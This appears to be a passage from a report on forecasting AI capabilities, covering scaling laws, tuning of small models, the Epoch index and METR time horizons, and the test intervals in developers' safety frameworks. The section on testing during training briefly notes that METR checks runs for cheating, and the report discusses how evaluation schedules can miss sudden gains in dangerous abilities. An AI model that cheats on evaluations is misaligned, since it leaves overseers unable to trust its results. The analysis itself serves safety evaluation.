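| Benchmark | Error with the usual score (%) | Error with log-probability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 38.6 | 5.9 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 23.6 | 1.0 |
| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 11.9 | 1.9 |
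| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 7.6 | 27.8 |
| Jeopardy (quiz questions) | 3.5 | 18.6 |

The two columns contain forecasts of different quantities. Someone who predicts the log-probability on GSM8K to within 6% still has to convert it into a number of solved problems.

Adding questions does not always help. Scores on 16 MMLU subjects, chosen for their high ratio of signal to noise, ranked the training datasets more accurately than scores on the full test did. Faulty questions may be part of the reason. In each of 20 MMLU subjects, at least 5% of the questions contain errors, and 10 of those subjects were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Averaging a model's scores over several late checkpoints is another remedy that takes little extra compute, and it reduced the forecast error on 20 of the 30 tasks.

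### Loss is predictable if the small models are well tuned

Small models also give misleading results when developers badly tune their hyperparameters, which are choices made before training, such as the learning rate. In their 2026 study, Lourie and colleagues needed to try 256 hyperparameter settings at each size to get an accurate scaling law for loss. With 64 settings the law was visible but imprecise, and with 4 they could not see it.

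Good settings are rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings gave a loss within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 28% chance of including such a setting for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. A developer who tries only a few settings will tend to overstate the losses of the smallest models most, which makes the curve too steep and the forecast too optimistic.

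Small models make a thorough search practical because compute grows with the square of model size when parameters and data increase together. Training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 1,024 models with 34 million, or 65,536 models with 4 million.

Lourie and colleagues used this approach to compare two positions for a Transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. The layers can go before each block's main calculations (pre-norm) or after them (post-norm), and researchers had taken years to settle on pre-norm. Pre-norm also did better in the new comparison across the sizes tested, and the comparison used about as much compute as five training runs of a billion-parameter model.

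Extending the curves much further gave different predictions depending on the assumed irreducible loss. Post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm if each design had its own irreducible loss, but pre-norm stayed ahead if both had the same one. Even with careful tuning, it was not possible to tell from the small models which assumption was right.

### Equal loss and equal ability

Choosing a design by its loss makes sense only if a lower loss brings better abilities. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) provides evidence that this holds for models with the same pretraining data. Lourie and colleagues note that it holds even when the models' hyperparameters or tokenizers differ. Their own results fit this pattern, since their pre-norm and post-norm models followed the same trend of accuracy against loss on several easy tests.

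This lets a developer compare designs without forecasting any ability. Suppose one design needs half as much compute as another to reach any given loss. Whether an ability appears at a loss of 2.2 or 1.9, the first design will gain it with half the compute. The developer can therefore choose the better design without knowing the threshold, but can't predict when the ability will appear.

The rule does not cover a change of training data, as the reversal on CoQA illustrates. Hu and colleagues found further evidence when they tested NeuNeu, their network for forecasting accuracy, on runs with different datasets. They compared the full version, which received the probability of every token in each text, with one that received only the average of those probabilities and another that received none. The version with the average forecast worse than the one with no probabilities on eight of the ten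 main tests. The full version beat both on all ten, so averaging discards useful information.

Equal ability is also only approximate for a single skill, since the step at which a model learns it can vary with the seed.

### Trends across the leading models

Forecasters can also ignore small models and extend the trend in the best models released so far. They plot this trend against time, so they assume that companies will keep increasing compute and improving their methods at the usual pace.

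The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines each model's scores on at least four of more than three dozen benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year.

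Once the new trend had begun, extending it would have given an accurate forecast. A straight line through the six record-setting reasoning models up to GPT-5 gives 162.1 for June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5. But a forecaster in June 2024 who expected 6 points a year would have predicted 142, about 20 points too low, which is as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The first result also somewhat overstates how accurate a forecast made in 2025 would have been, because it uses Epoch AI's later estimates of the scores.

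The change appeared in more than one measure of progress. Epoch AI fitted several curves to each of four measures and compared how well the curves predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models.

One of those three comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it should complete half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) got the same doubling time, 196 days, when it combined older estimates with results from a larger set of tasks.

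Recent progress has been faster than this trend predicts. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. At one doubling every 196 days, the horizon would reach 16 hours in February 2027. But when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. This suggests that the best models reached that range many months ahead of the long-run trend.

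The measurements are also weakest for long tasks, where forecasters now need them most. Of METR's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, it had timed people on only 5 and estimated how long people would take on the rest.

Predictions about the effects of AI progress can fail even when inputs such as compute grow as expected. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compares a detailed scenario of rapid AI development with what happened. Compute grew mostly on pace, but AI sped up AI research less than predicted, mainly because the forecasters had overestimated how large the speed-up already was at the start of 2025.

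### A jump beneath a smooth average

Broad measures change smoothly partly because they combine many abilities. Suppose an index is the average of 40 test scores, and in one year 39 of them rise by 3 points while a test of hacking rises from 0 to 80%. The average rises by 4.9 points instead of 3, which looks like a good year overall and doesn't reveal the jump in hacking. The Epoch index is more complicated than an average, but its uncertainty is large enough to hide a change of this kind. The 90% range for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8. A model also needs only four benchmark scores to get an index score, so the benchmarks used may not include a test of the dangerous ability.

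In METR's results, a model's success varies widely even among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. A developer therefore cannot tell from a smooth rise in the overall horizon which tasks the next model will suddenly be able to do.

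### Testing during training

Developers' early safety frameworks dealt with unforeseen gains in ability by requiring tests at intervals, including during training. The intervals were measured in effective compute, which counts better training methods as if they were extra compute. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set the interval at a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework aimed for sixfold. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned to test every three months for gains from fine-tuning. All three companies have since revised these documents, so these figures may not match their current rules.

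The two largest GPT-3 models differed nearly 14-fold in compute. Testing at every doubling would have added three measurements between them, while testing at every fourfold or sixfold increase would have added one. Even one extra test might have revealed a gradual improvement in three-digit addition over that range, but all three schedules could have missed the start of an improvement that occurred within a single doubling.

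Frequent testing also takes time. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs per model, and then checks them for cheating and technical faults. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks, during which training may continue.

A developer can gain time by responding when a model shows a weaker ability that should come before the dangerous one. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a safety margin of this kind. The margin works only if the weaker ability appears first, and early enough for the developer to respond. Choosing that ability therefore requires the kind of forecast that often can't be made from small models.
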